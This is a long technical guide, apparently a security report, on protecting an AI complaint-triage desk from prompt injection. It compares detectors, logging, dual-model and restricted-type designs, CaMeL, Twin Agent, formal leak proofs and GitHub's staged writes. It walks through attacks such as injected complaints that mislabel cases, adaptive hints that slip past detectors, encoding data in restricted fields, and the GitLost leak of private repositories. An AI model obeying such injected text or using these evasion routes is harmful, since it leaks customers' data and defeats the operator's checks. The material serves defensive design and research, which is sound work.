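The desk would miss attacks if, to save time, its staff read only the submissions that the detector is unsure about. In *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), three detectors from two suppliers missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the type of attack. They were on average at least 99% confident that the missed attacks were harmless, so almost none of those attacks would have been in the uncertain group. All three also missed the same kind of attack, in which text inside a document changes the form of the model's answer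 without mentioning anything harmful.

A detector also looks for instructions, so it offers little protection against false claims such as an invented smell of gas.

### Signals from outside the model

To notice a silent failure, the operator needs records that come from something other than the hijacked model. TrendAI recommends logging every tool call with its full input and output, the text that triggered it and the time. A database's own log records the commands but not which ticket caused them. The software that connects a model to its tools may not keep a fuller log unless the operator sets one up. In the encryption case, a full log of tool calls would have preserved the ticket and the passphrase even if the attacker had later deleted the ticket. The database might have lost its own copy within hours, depending on its settings.

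A log does not alert anyone by itself, and a wrongly assigned low priority looks the same in it as a correct one. Logging also puts customers' data in one more place that the desk has to protect.

Fixed rules can trigger alarms when certain events appear in the log. TrendAI suggests alarms for an agent that changes the structure of a database, queries a table it has no reason to use, or makes more tool calls than one task should need. It prefers these to alarms for unusual behaviour, which can go off falsely because a model's behaviour varies between runs. Fixed rules can also cause false alarms and need adjusting, since staff change databases too and an unusually long complaint may need extra calls. They miss any attack that uses normal operations in normal numbers, including any that only produces a wrong label.

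The desk can also plant canary records, which are fake customer accounts that no real task involves, and raise an alarm when the model opens one. These work well against a model that reads many accounts at once, but they won't catch someone who wants only his neighbour's account. Backups and legitimate searches across all accounts would also set off false alarms unless the desk exempts them. TrendAI gives no measured detection or false-alarm rates for any of these methods.

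**Planted test submissions** help detect wrong labels. The desk submits invented complaints whose correct labels it already knows, including some with known attacks, and checks how the triage model handles them. Suppose it sends 50 attacks a day and 5% normally succeed, or two or three a day. If a change to the model doubled that rate, the desk might not notice on the first day, but after a week it would see about 35 successes instead of the usual 17 or 18.

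These tests measure how vulnerable the model is, but they don't show whether a real submission has hijacked it, because the model usually starts afresh with each case. They also cover only attacks that the desk already knows, and Nasr and colleagues show how misleading a fixed set can be. After a false alarm, an engineer has to take some time to find out that the model's output merely varied. A specialist might also act on an invented gas leak, so the desk's code must remove the test cases before they reach anyone.

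**Alarms on routing and attachment rates** track how many cases go to each team and how many records the model attaches. The desk's specialists normally receive 200 cases a day. If complaints arrive independently, this number typically varies by about 14 (the square root of 200), so an alarm set at 242 would go off by chance less than once a year. The attack described earlier, which causes 150 needless escalations a day, would trigger the alarm at once, but ten hijacked cases or one buried complaint would not.

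Real events are a bigger source of false alarms here than chance. A storm or a faulty product can double the number of urgent complaints in a day, and someone then has to check whether they are genuine. Watching more counts also adds false alarms. With 50 counts, one would cross its limit by chance every week or two. For attached records, the desk can use a stricter rule, with an alarm whenever a case file contains two customers' records. The false alarms would come from cases that legitimately involve two customers, such as a parcel delivered to the wrong house.

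The desk tests whether the submitted text changed the outcome by running the triage model again with the same instructions and company records but without that text. The attacker has no influence over this second run, so a difference between the two results must come from the submitted text or from chance.

This comparison is nearly useless for priorities, because a genuine report of a gas leak should change the result. It suits outcomes that the text should not affect, such as which customer's records the model requests. Random variation is also a problem here. If results flipped by chance as often as in Canale's tests, about 10% of the time, they would differ between runs in about 1,000 of the desk's 10,000 daily cases. The second run also nearly doubles the number of model calls the desk pays for.

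There appear to be no published tests of this exact method. The closest tested method is MELON, a defence that Nasr and colleagues attacked. It keeps the outside text in the second run but replaces the user's request with a harmless one. If the model makes the same tool calls again, MELON attributes them to the outside text. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Removing the outside text from the second run would prevent the attacker from using it to influence that run, but comparing the runs could still miss an attack that requested something the model might have done anyway.

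## Keeping submitted text away from the model that holds authority

An operator can assume that any model that reads submissions will eventually be hijacked, and give that model no permissions it could misuse. The permissions belong to a second model, or to ordinary code, that never reads the submitted text. This protection doesn't depend on checkers, detectors or alarms spotting signs of a hijack. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) traces this separation to a 2003 design for operating systems, in which one process held the sensitive permissions and less trusted processes could use them only through a narrow interface.

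### The dual-model pattern

Simon Willison proposed a version for language models in April 2023, which Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe in detail. A privileged model receives the user's instructions, plans the work and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them is a controller, an ordinary program that calls the tools and the quarantined model when the privileged model asks for them. (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call it the orchestrator, but unlike the orchestrators in the experiments described earlier, it contains no model.)

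The privileged model can use a value without reading it, because it refers to the value by name. Suppose an employee at the complaint desk asks an assistant to forward a complaint to the courier it mentions:

1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and asks for the courier's email address.
2. The quarantined model reads the complaint and returns an address.
3. The controller stores the address under a name, such as ADDRESS_1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
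4. The privileged model asks to send the complaint to ADDRESS_1.
5. The controller replaces the name with the real address as it sends the email.

The submitter cannot use the complaint to instruct the privileged model, because no part of the complaint enters that model's prompt. But he can still choose the address the email is sent to, which may be his own. The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the contents of the values those actions use.

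This strict form also doesn't suit triage, because a model that sees only the name COMPLAINT_1 cannot distinguish a gas leak from a late parcel. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of withholding submitted text. They used 232 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports with tests that check whether a repair works, and added an attack to each report. An unprotected agent running GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out 97% of the attacks. When a privileged model had to work without the report or any information from it, both figures fell to zero.

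### Patterns that suit triage

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list six design patterns, including Willison's. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so each pattern limits what the agent can do. These limits hamper triage less than most work because triage follows the same steps for every complaint, and four of the patterns fit it well.

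| Pattern | How it works | Use at the complaint desk | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Choosing a queue | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text | Making the same lookups for every complaint | Change what a planned call contains |
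| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer; code or another model combines the answers | Reading each submission in isolation | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Context minimisation | The system removes a text from the prompt once the model has used it | Drafting a reply from the category and the records alone | Affect only what the model did before the removal |

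Map-reduce is the closest match. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches a folder for invoices. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by putting a real invoice in the folder. Similarly, a hijacked model that reads one complaint can wrongly mark that complaint as urgent, but the submitter could have got the same result by falsely reporting a smell of gas.

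The isolation matters most if the desk wants to save money by sorting complaints in batches. If one prompt contained 20 complaints, an instruction in the first could change the labels of the other 19. With map-reduce, an attacker can affect only his own case. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend map-reduce and the dual-model pattern for CV screening, another triage task.

### Answers of restricted types

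Jacob and colleagues let the privileged model learn something about the untrusted text, but only in forms that cannot hold an instruction. They allow whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and single items from a list that the designer wrote in advance. Their method, type-directed privilege separation, has four steps:

1. The designer decides which facts the privileged model needs and creates a form with a typed field for each.
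2. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and fills in the form.
3. The model provider's structured-output feature restricts the answer to the form's format. A list of values may have only a small number of entries.
4. The privileged model reads the form and chooses its actions. Free text can pass only as a named value that this model cannot read.

They built three agents this way. For a shopping agent, the quarantined model scored each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and, separately, on its relevance. The privileged model received the median of each score and the number of reviews. For a calendar agent, the quarantined model turned emails into a list of one-hour slots. For a bug-fixing agent, it returned a bug type from a list of 52, a difficulty level, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code.

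The shopping and calendar agents, which ran GPT-4o, completed as many tasks as unprotected versions, while attack success rates fell from 31.7% and 63% to zero. The bug-fixing agent ran GPT-5.2 on 180 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Its attack success rate fell from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs it fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45%. Jacob and colleagues attribute this loss to the agent not seeing the text of the bug reports, since natural language often helps in finding the fault. Designing the form for this agent also took considerable testing, so the method needs more preparation for complex tasks.

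The zeros are weak evidence about attacks on the answers themselves, because each agent faced one fixed attack text, which targeted a model with control over tools. An attacker who knew the design would try to falsify the quarantined model's scores instead. In the shopping test, one false score among many would barely move the median, but a complaint desk gets only one answer for each submission. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent manipulation through false information.

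### How much can pass through the form

The number of possible answers sets a limit on how much an attacker can communicate through the form. Suppose the complaint desk's form has six categories, four priorities and a yes-or-no flag for case escalation. There are 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 possible answers. Information theory measures such a choice in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question:

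log₂ 48 ≈ 5.6 bits per submission

A free-text summary can carry far more. If it has 200 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000, the limit is:

200 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 3,300 bits

This is about 600 times as much. Almost all of these possible summaries are gibberish, and a normal summary carries much less information, but a hijacked model does not have to write a normal one.

A small number of answers also makes the next stage easy to test. The desk's engineers can run it on all 48 forms, which they cannot do with summaries.

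An attacker can still encode a message in an answer whose type is restricted. A whole number of up to 50 digits, for example, can carry about 166 bits, enough for a 20-character phrase. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for this reason, and a designer should also limit the range of every number.

Adding fields to the form can make triage more accurate, but it also widens the channel. Suppose the form also records whether the submitter reports a smell of gas and the day in the past year on which he says a parcel was due. The number of possible answers rises to 48 × 2 × 365 = 35,040, or 15.1 bits. That is still too little to carry a useful instruction, and a program could test every combination.

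The limit applies to each submission, so an attacker can send more bits by making more submissions. One hundred submissions can carry about 560 bits if a later model reads all the answers together, for example to write a weekly report. The priority field's two bits are also enough to move a gas leak report from the top of the queue to the bottom, so the number of bits does not measure the possible harm.

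### CaMeL

Some tasks need values that no short list can contain, such as an address or a paragraph of a letter. CaMeL, a 2025 design that builds on the dual-model pattern, lets these values through but tracks where they came from. It is an example of code-then-execute, another of the six patterns. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues and Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, describe how its parts work:

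1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program that carries it out.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. If a step requires understanding outside text, the interpreter passes that text to a quarantined model, which returns a value in a fixed format.
3. The interpreter tags each value according to its origin, for instance as private or public. A value derived from a private one is also private.
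4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. It can refuse, for example, to send a private value to an outsider.

The tags serve the same purpose as the taint label and can also record whether a value is confidential. Suppose a user asks CaMeL to email today's schedule to his boss. The program reads the calendar, has a quarantined model format the entries and sends the result to the boss's address. Text hidden in a calendar entry could change the body of the email, but it could not change the recipient or make the program send another one.

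Hu and colleagues tested CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo's simulated office and banking tasks. The attack success rate fell from 41.5% to zero, but the share of tasks completed halved, from 61.9% to 30.9%. To save computation, they gave the privileged model three attempts at each program instead of the default ten. They say CaMeL's developers reported a completion rate of about 35%, so the smaller number of attempts explains little of the loss. However, Hu and colleagues were promoting a rival design, and they ran CaMeL on only one model.

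A program written before the agent has read anything cannot adapt to what the agent later finds, which Hu and colleagues consider the main weakness of such designs. This weakness should matter much less for the complaint desk, because its programmers already know that each complaint needs a category, a priority and a few records. They can write the program once, without a model. The desk would still have to protect the handoffs between its stages, because CaMeL protects one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment with job applications, described earlier, showed how an attack can pass between agents that each use CaMeL.

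### Twin Agent

Twin Agent, the design by Hu and colleagues, allows free text but keeps it very short. It relies on their observation that attacks on the strongest current models tend to need long texts. One model, the Explore Agent, is quarantined, and the other, the Safe Agent, is privileged. They work through a task together:

1. The Explore Agent reads the untrusted text and everything the Safe Agent has done so far.
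2. It may write a hint of up to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task, about what the Safe Agent should do next.
3. Code cuts or blocks any hint that is too long. A detector, which is another language model, blocks hints that look like an injection.
4. The Safe Agent reads the hint, which its prompt describes as untrusted background information, and chooses an action.
5. Both models see the Safe Agent's action in the shared history, and the next round begins.

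The Explore Agent can keep its hints short because it has the Safe Agent's findings so far. Each hint only needs to supply the fact that the Safe Agent lacks at that moment, not summarise the whole bug report.

A hint can still carry much more information than the complaint desk's form. A 100-character hint that may use any of the 95 printable characters on an ordinary English keyboard can carry about 657 bits, nearly 120 times as much as a choice among the form's 48 possible answers. A long task may also involve many hints.

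Hu and colleagues first tested Twin Agent against fixed attacks, which rarely or never succeeded. They then wrote an adaptive attack for the bug-fixing tasks. An attacking model spent up to 100 rounds developing each of 20 malicious hints, and text in the bug report made the Explore Agent pass one of them on. The Explore Agent complied every time when tested alone, so security depended on the detector and the Safe Agent.

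In the full test, the detector let at least one malicious hint through in 57 of 232 tasks. The Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of those 57, an overall attack success rate of 4.7%. None of the 11 attacks worked again when the researchers repeated each task five times, which suggests that chance played a large part. Attacks that succeed by chance are still a risk for an operator whose attackers can submit as often as they like.

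Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. With hints of 50 or 100 characters, Twin Agent costs about twice as much per task as a single agent. The complaint desk would gain little from using it for sorting, because a form already supplies what the next stage needs. Twin Agent could be more useful for an assistant that helps specialists investigate a case in many steps, since nobody can list in advance all the facts it might need.

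### Attack success and lost function compared

The table gives the results for all four designs. In the last two columns, the first number is for the unprotected agent and the second is for the protected one. The table covers only fixed attacks, so it omits the 4.7% from the adaptive test of Twin Agent.

| Design | Tasks | Model | Tasks completed (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
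| Strict separation | Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 61.2 → 0 | 97.0 → 0 |
| Restricted types | Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8 → 22.4 | 31.7 → 0 |
| Restricted types | Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0 → 91.0 | 63.0 → 0 |
| Restricted types | Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3 → 45.0 | 98.9 → 0 |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9 → 30.9 | 41.5 → 0 |
| Twin Agent | Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 61.2 → 62.5 | 97.0 → 0 |
| Twin Agent | AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9 → 62.9 | 41.5 → 0.1 |
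| Twin Agent | Customer records and finance | GPT-5.2 | 95.0 → 95.0 | 10.0 → 3.3 |
| Twin Agent | Customer records and finance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7 → 93.3 | 26.7 → 3.3 |

The bug-fixing results are only roughly comparable because the two research teams used different sets of tasks. Twin Agent completed slightly more AgentDojo tasks overall, but its completion rate on tasks involving the chat program Slack fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

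In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue for the same division of labour, in which a model with few permissions reads the untrusted text and a separate component with more permissions acts. They report no experiments but propose targets, including no forbidden tool calls and a loss of less than 10% in task success. By those targets, restricted types did well on the two simple tasks but reduced task success too much on bug fixing. Twin Agent met the target for task success on every set of tasks, but some attacks got through. Sorting complaints resembles the calendar task much more than bug fixing, because a few values chosen from short lists contain most of what the next stage needs.

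### Machine-checked definitions of a leak

Tests can show that particular attacks failed, but not that every attack will fail. Dongol therefore defines a leak mathematically and proves which designs prevent one. Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checked every step.

The definition compares a real agent with a reference agent. Both carry out the same fixed plan, and the same monitor, a piece of trusted code, allows or refuses each of their tool calls. They differ only in that the real agent's model may follow instructions in untrusted text, while the reference agent's model never does.

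The real agent leaks if an attacker can send it the same text in two runs that differ only in a secret and see different results, because he can then tell the two secrets apart. The agent is *relatively secure* if, for every such leak, he could also have told the same two secrets apart by sending some text to the reference agent. This definition permits anything the plan discloses by design, such as a complaint desk telling customers their delivery dates. An older definition, noninterference, allows no private information to affect what an outsider sees, so no useful complaint desk could satisfy it.

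Dongol applied this definition to three versions of the dual-model pattern. In each, the quarantined model reads a user's private notes together with an email from the attacker, then answers a question for the plan.

- **Without tags, the design leaks.** The plan sends the answer to the attacker as a reply. The email cannot add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model quote the notes, and the planned reply then delivers them.
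- **With CaMeL-style tags, it does not leak.** The monitor refuses to send anything derived from the notes. The proof covers everything the quarantined model could possibly answer. But the monitor also refuses the honest reply, because the model read the notes before writing it.
- **A plan that branches on the answer leaks despite the tags.** Here the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the answer. Both numbers are public, so both pass the monitor's check. If the email makes the answer depend on the notes, the attacker learns one bit about them.

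CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values with the conditions they depended on. It is designed to prevent the third kind of leak, but Dongol did not model it.

Triage always branches on the model's answer, so this last result matters to the complaint desk. Suppose the quarantined model sees both the complaint and an internal fraud score from 0 to 99, which the desk never tells customers. An injected instruction could make the priority depend on the score, and the submitter might guess the priority from how quickly he gets a reply. If he could reliably distinguish all four priorities, four submissions would be enough to find the exact score, because four priorities can be combined in 4⁴ = 256 ways and there are only 100 possible scores. The desk can prevent this by never showing the quarantined model anything that the submitter is not allowed to know.

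Dongol also proves, more generally, that an agent with tools is relatively secure whatever its plan if, as soon as it reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injected instruction causes a single tool call, that whether the model obeys does not depend on the secret, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. An agent that handles one case after another needs its tools back, but the monitor may restore them only in a new session, after the system has erased everything the model retained from the last case.

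The definition covers only information leaks, and Dongol explicitly excludes attacks that make an agent act wrongly without revealing anything. A triage stage that gave every gas leak the lowest priority could still satisfy it. A monitor that refuses every tool call would also satisfy it, so the operator has to measure usefulness separately.

The basic definition does not measure how much the attacker learns, either. Suppose a service lets a caller make one guess at a secret code and says whether it is right. An injection that revealed the whole code would count as relatively secure, because for any two codes, some guess would distinguish them. Dongol gives a stronger version that rejects this case.

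The proofs concern simplified models of agents. They apply to a real system only if it meets their assumptions, including that its language model can reach tools and outside text only through the monitor. An image that loads automatically when someone opens a reply would break one of these assumptions.

### The complaint desk's new triage stage

The complaint desk can rebuild its triage stage around the form with 48 possible answers:

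1. The intake code stores the submission in the case file and keeps the customer number from the login in a separate field.
2. A quarantined model reads the submission and the desk's sorting instructions. It starts afresh for each case, with no tools, customer records or web access.
3. The model returns a category, a priority and a case escalation flag. If any value is missing or not on its list, the code sends the case to a person.
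4. The code looks up the category in a table that lists the responsible team and the records it needs. It fetches those records using the stored customer number.
5. The code places the case in the team's queue. Employees can read the original submission, but the code withholds it from every model that has tools or access to protected data.

The triage stage no longer has a privileged model, because its plan never changes and ordinary code can carry it out. A desk with more varied work could use a privileged model for step 4, as long as the model read the form and not the complaint.

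The last step is essential. If the refund model imagined earlier could open the case file, the whole submission would reach a model with authority, and the 5.6-bit limit would have no effect. The drafting model can follow the context-minimisation pattern and work from the category and the attached records. Employees can write replies that need more detail. If the desk also wants the drafting model to read the complaint, it should treat that model as quarantined and show it only records the submitter is entitled to see.

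| Triage outcome | Still possible? | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Needless case escalation | Yes | Get the flag set or a high priority assigned |
| Suppression | Yes | Get the lowest priority or an unsuitable category |
| Wrong team | Yes, among the teams in the table | Choose a team through the category, but not add a case note that recommends an action |
| Wrongly attached records | Only the submitter's own | Cause the wrong team to see some of his records |

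If ten submissions a day hijack the triage model, as in the invented figures used earlier, ten cases still get wrong labels, so the attacker can influence the queue. But the attacker can no longer use the model to open a neighbour's account or put an instruction in a note for another model.

Limiting the answers available on the form can reduce that influence. The contractor who wanted his fault report suppressed could get it marked as a duplicate, and the desk would then close it. If the form has no "duplicate" category, the model cannot close a case this way. Ordinary code could look for duplicates by comparing order numbers and dates, and a person could confirm them before closing a case.

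The redesign also has drawbacks. Some complaints will fit none of the categories, so a person will have to read them. If these make up 2% of the 10,000 daily submissions (an invented share), reading them at three minutes each takes 10 hours of staff time a day. Specialists also lose the model's free-text summary, unless the desk shows it to them as unverified text and keeps it away from other models.

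The quarantined model may also be easier to deceive with false claims, because it cannot check a complaint against the company's records. In Canale's tests on security alerts, such records helped a model judge what it read. The desk can recover part of this benefit by adding fields for specific claims, such as whether the customer says a parcel never arrived. Code can then compare the answer with the delivery record and send any contradiction to an employee.

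## Turning model output into proposals that separate code checks and applies

The complaint desk's form limits what a quarantined model can pass on, but software still has to act on the answers by moving cases, attaching records and sending replies. If that software carries out each answer as soon as the model writes it, a hijacked model acts with the software's permissions. The desk can avoid this by treating each answer as a proposed action, a structured request that has no effect until another component applies it.

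Three components then share the work. The model writes the proposed action in a fixed format. A policy gate, which is ordinary program code outside any model, allows the action, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. An applying program carries out allowed actions and has permission for only that one kind of action.

The gate reads the fields of the proposal and facts from the desk's own systems, such as whether the customer logged in. It never interprets the complaint, so text in a submission cannot change its rules. But it can enforce only what a programmer can write as a rule. For example, it can check that "low" is an allowed priority, but not whether "low" is the right priority for a report of a gas leak.

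### Four outputs at the complaint desk

A model with a single free-form output might write: "Urgent gas leak. Attach the payment history, send to the safety team and tell the customer that an engineer is coming." Ordinary code can't reliably check text like this, so another model would have to interpret it, and injected text could influence that model too. The output also combines four decisions with different risks.

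The desk therefore splits the output into four proposed actions. Its form, which has 48 possible answers, already contains a label and a yes-or-no flag for escalating the case. The desk replaces the flag with a choice of four reasons, lets the triage model request one extra type of record, and also treats the drafting model's reply as a proposal.

| Proposed action | Fields | What the policy gate checks | If a check fails |
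|---|---|---|---|
| Label | One of six categories; one of four priorities | Both values are on their lists, and the case has exactly one label | An employee sorts the case |
| Escalation request | None, or one of four reasons, such as danger to life | The reason is on the list and does not contradict the priority | An employee looks at the case promptly |
| Attachment request | None, or one of four record types | The submitter logged in, the category justifies this type of record, and the receiving team may see it | The code attaches nothing, and the team can look up the record |
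| Reply text | Up to 2,000 characters | The text has no links or images, its amounts and dates match the records, and the submitter may see everything the drafting model read | The draft stays unsent, and an employee writes the reply |

Like the safer lookup described earlier, the attachment request has no field for an account number. The reply has no recipient field because the code takes the address from the customer's account.

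The three triage outputs now allow 6 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 600 combinations, or about 9.2 bits, still too few to carry a useful instruction. The reply text can carry far more information, so the desk shows it only to people and never passes it to a model with tools.

Programmers often write gates that reject a proposal whenever something goes wrong. That is the right default for attachments and replies, which the desk can send later. Rejecting a label or escalation request could leave an emergency with no priority, so these failures go to an employee, as incomplete forms already do.

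Code can catch some mistakes by comparing the model's outputs with one another. If the model gives danger to life as the reason for an escalation but also assigns the lowest priority, one of the two must be wrong. The comparison is less useful against hijacking, because an attacker can inject instructions to give wrong answers that are consistent with one another.

The programs that apply proposals need very little access. One can write only to the queue. Another adds records to the case file, using the credential for that case and customer. A third sends email to the address on the account and cannot open the customer database. If a bug in the gate lets through a bad label, the queue program still can't send an email.

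The code that checks proposals should also limit how often a model can retry. If it returned detailed errors and accepted unlimited attempts, it would help a hijacked model find a proposal that passes.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows stages its writes

GitHub has built a system of this kind for software projects. Users describe a job in plain English, such as triaging new issues, and a compiler turns the description into a GitHub workflow that runs an AI agent. The system became generally available on October 28, 2026, according to Rojas (2026), *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. In *Under the hood*, its March 2026 explanation of the design, GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, so the company decides to "stage and vet all writes".

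GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated October 1, gives the current rules. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.) Together with GitHub's *Security Architecture*, it describes a run as follows:

1. Before any run, the workflow's author lists the operations that the agent may propose, such as creating an issue or adding a comment, and can set a maximum number for each.
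2. When an issue arrives, code cleans its text. It disables mentions of other users, converts HTML tags to plain text, removes links to unapproved sites and cuts very long submissions.
3. The agent reads the issue with a token that cannot write to GitHub. A firewall restricts the sites it can contact.
4. To propose a comment, the agent calls a tool with the text. A gateway checks the format and adds the request to a file, but nothing changes on GitHub yet.
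5. After the agent has finished, a threat-detection job examines the file.
6. A separate job with write permission checks each request again and applies the ones that pass.

The last job must follow a fixed order. It checks the format, counts the requests of each type, cleans the text, filters links, confirms the target repository and resolves references to other items. If any step fails, the job does not write anything. Each job should have only the permissions its operations need, so a job that creates issues cannot change code.

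The agent gets an immediate error if a request has the wrong format, but the other checks happen after the agent has stopped running. A hijacked agent therefore can't adjust its requests within a run to get past those checks.

If an author allows three new issues and the agent proposes five, the job rejects all five, because accepting the first three would let a hijacked agent put its own requests at the front. A complaint desk could apply the same rule to the proposals in a single case. For the daily total of case escalations, an alarm is better than a limit, because an attacker could use up the limit with false emergencies and block the real ones.

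Some protections depend on settings. The filter on outgoing links works only if the author has listed the permitted sites. The specification also contradicts itself about writes to other repositories. One passage requires the job to reject them if the author has listed no permitted repositories, while another describes an empty list as imposing no restriction. An organisation that relies on this limit should test it.

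The agent's stored notes also need protection, because one run can leave text for the next. GitHub gives each run one of four trust levels and keeps separate notes for each level. A less trusted run can read notes from a more trusted one but cannot write to them. For these notes, the rule closes the kind of route that Cline's shared build cache left open.

GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes the detection job in step 5, in which a second model receives the proposed outputs, any code changes and the workflow's instructions. The model outputs a yes or no for each of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. Any yes, or a failure of the job, stops every write.

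By default, this detector uses the same AI engine as the agent, so the two may well make the same mistakes. Authors can choose another engine or add conventional scanners. The detector also reads text that a hijacked agent may have written, which could influence its verdict. But it has no write permission, so the worst it can do is wrongly pass a request, which the ordinary code in step 6 must still approve.

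GitHub acknowledges in the specification that an agent can still produce plausible but unsuitable content within its limits, such as a wrong label on an issue. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) adds that the protections do not cover workflows whose authors grant direct write permissions or add custom jobs.

### GitLost

Staged writes did not prevent a leak that the security company Noma disclosed on July 6, 2026. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that ran when someone assigned an issue in a public repository. The agent read the issue's title and text and could post a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

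1. Levi's team opened a public issue that looked like an ordinary request from a sales executive but contained instructions for the agent.
2. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow.
3. The agent fetched a README file, a project's introductory document, from a public repository and another from a private one.
4. The workflow posted the contents of both as a comment that anyone could read.

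The attacker needed only the ability to open an issue. GitHub had a safeguard against this kind of disclosure, but it failed in the test.

The comment would have passed most of the checks in the October specification. Adding a comment was a permitted operation, there was only one, and it went to the workflow's own repository. A README file usually contains no password or suspicious link for a filter to remove. The detection model might have flagged the comment, but only if it identified the text as private.

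Levi considers this a product flaw because the system did not separate its operator's instructions from untrusted text. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, he stresses that the agent has credentials for repositories the attacker cannot open. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* also presents it as a flaw in GitHub's system.

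Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) puts more of the blame on the workflow's settings. A workflow that answers public issues rarely needs to read private code. If this one had had access only to the public repository, it would have had nothing private to post. *Security Architecture* supports this reading, stating that staging does not protect against permissions wrongly allocated in the configuration.

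GitHub's response is known mainly from secondhand accounts. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not documented the problem and that Noma said no code could fix it. *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a newsletter from the security vendor Kiteworks, reported that GitHub then updated its documentation, but that Noma maintained the design flaw remained.

Both readings are partly right. The workflow's author gave the agent more access than its task required, and narrower access would have prevented the leak whatever the agent did. But GitHub's software handled both the private file and the public comment, and could have compared them. GitHub had promised controls based on whether a repository is public or private in *Under the hood*, four months before Noma's disclosure. So Noma is right to doubt that code can fix the injection, but code could have blocked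 the leak.

### Comparing what the model read with who will see the output

In GitLost, the agent could read too much data, and an allowed output included some of it. Separate rules governed what the agent could read and what it could write, but no rule connected the two. The missing check would compare the sensitivity of everything the model has read with who can see each output.

The simplest way to express sensitivity is to list who may read an item. Let *R* be the set of everything the model has read in a session. For each item *r* in *R*, readers(*r*) is the set of people allowed to see it. For a proposed output *o*, audience(*o*) is the set of people who would see it. The gate allows *o* only if

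audience(*o*) ⊆ readers(*r*) for every *r* in *R*

In words, everyone who will see the output must already have the right to see everything the model read. The comment in GitLost breaks this rule because anyone could read the comment, but only some people could read the private file. The table applies the rule to the complaint desk.

| Proposed output | Audience | Most restricted item the model read | Decision |
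|---|---|---|---|
| Reply about a late parcel | The submitter | His own delivery record | Allow |
| Reply about a late parcel | The submitter | An internal fraud score | Hold |
| Reply about a parcel left next door | The submitter | The neighbour's delivery record | Hold |
| Payment history attached to a refund case | The refund team | The submitter's payment history | Allow |
| Payment history attached to a delivery case | A team without access to payments | The submitter's payment history | Refuse |

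The gate has to treat everything the model read as a possible source of its output, even if none of it seems to appear there. A model can paraphrase a private document, translate it or answer a question about it, and a search for copied sentences would miss all three. The software that fetches the data must record what the model read, because a hijacked model could leave items out.

The taint label marks data that an outsider may have influenced, and this comparison adds a check on whether the outsider is allowed to see the data. A customer's own complaint is tainted, but the pipeline can safely send it back to him. It must not send him an internal fraud score, even though the score is trustworthy. Dongol's design with CaMeL-style tags enforces much the same rule.

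Distinguishing only public from private data would have stopped GitLost, but it would miss leaks inside an organisation. Two private repositories may have different readers, and a comment in one can expose the contents of the other. At the complaint desk, almost all the data is private, so the gate must check who may see each record.

GitHub's October specification includes a version of this check. By default, private workflows may not send data to places the public can see. An author can turn this restriction off, except in strict mode. It is unclear from the specification whether the default would have stopped GitLost, whose workflow ran in a public repository. According to Rojas, the general release also added isolated areas meant to prevent leaks when a workflow spans several repositories.

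The comparison blocks some harmless outputs. If the drafting model had to read an internal note for a hypothetical 3% of replies, the gate would hold 300 drafts a day, even if most of them revealed nothing from the notes. Checking them at three minutes each would take employees 15 hours a day.

Long sessions make this worse, because the set of items read can only grow. An assistant that worked through twenty customers' cases in one session would soon be unable to write to any of them. The desk avoids this by starting a new session for each case and giving the model only the records it needs. The check then rarely blocks anything, but it still catches mistakes where someone has granted too much access.

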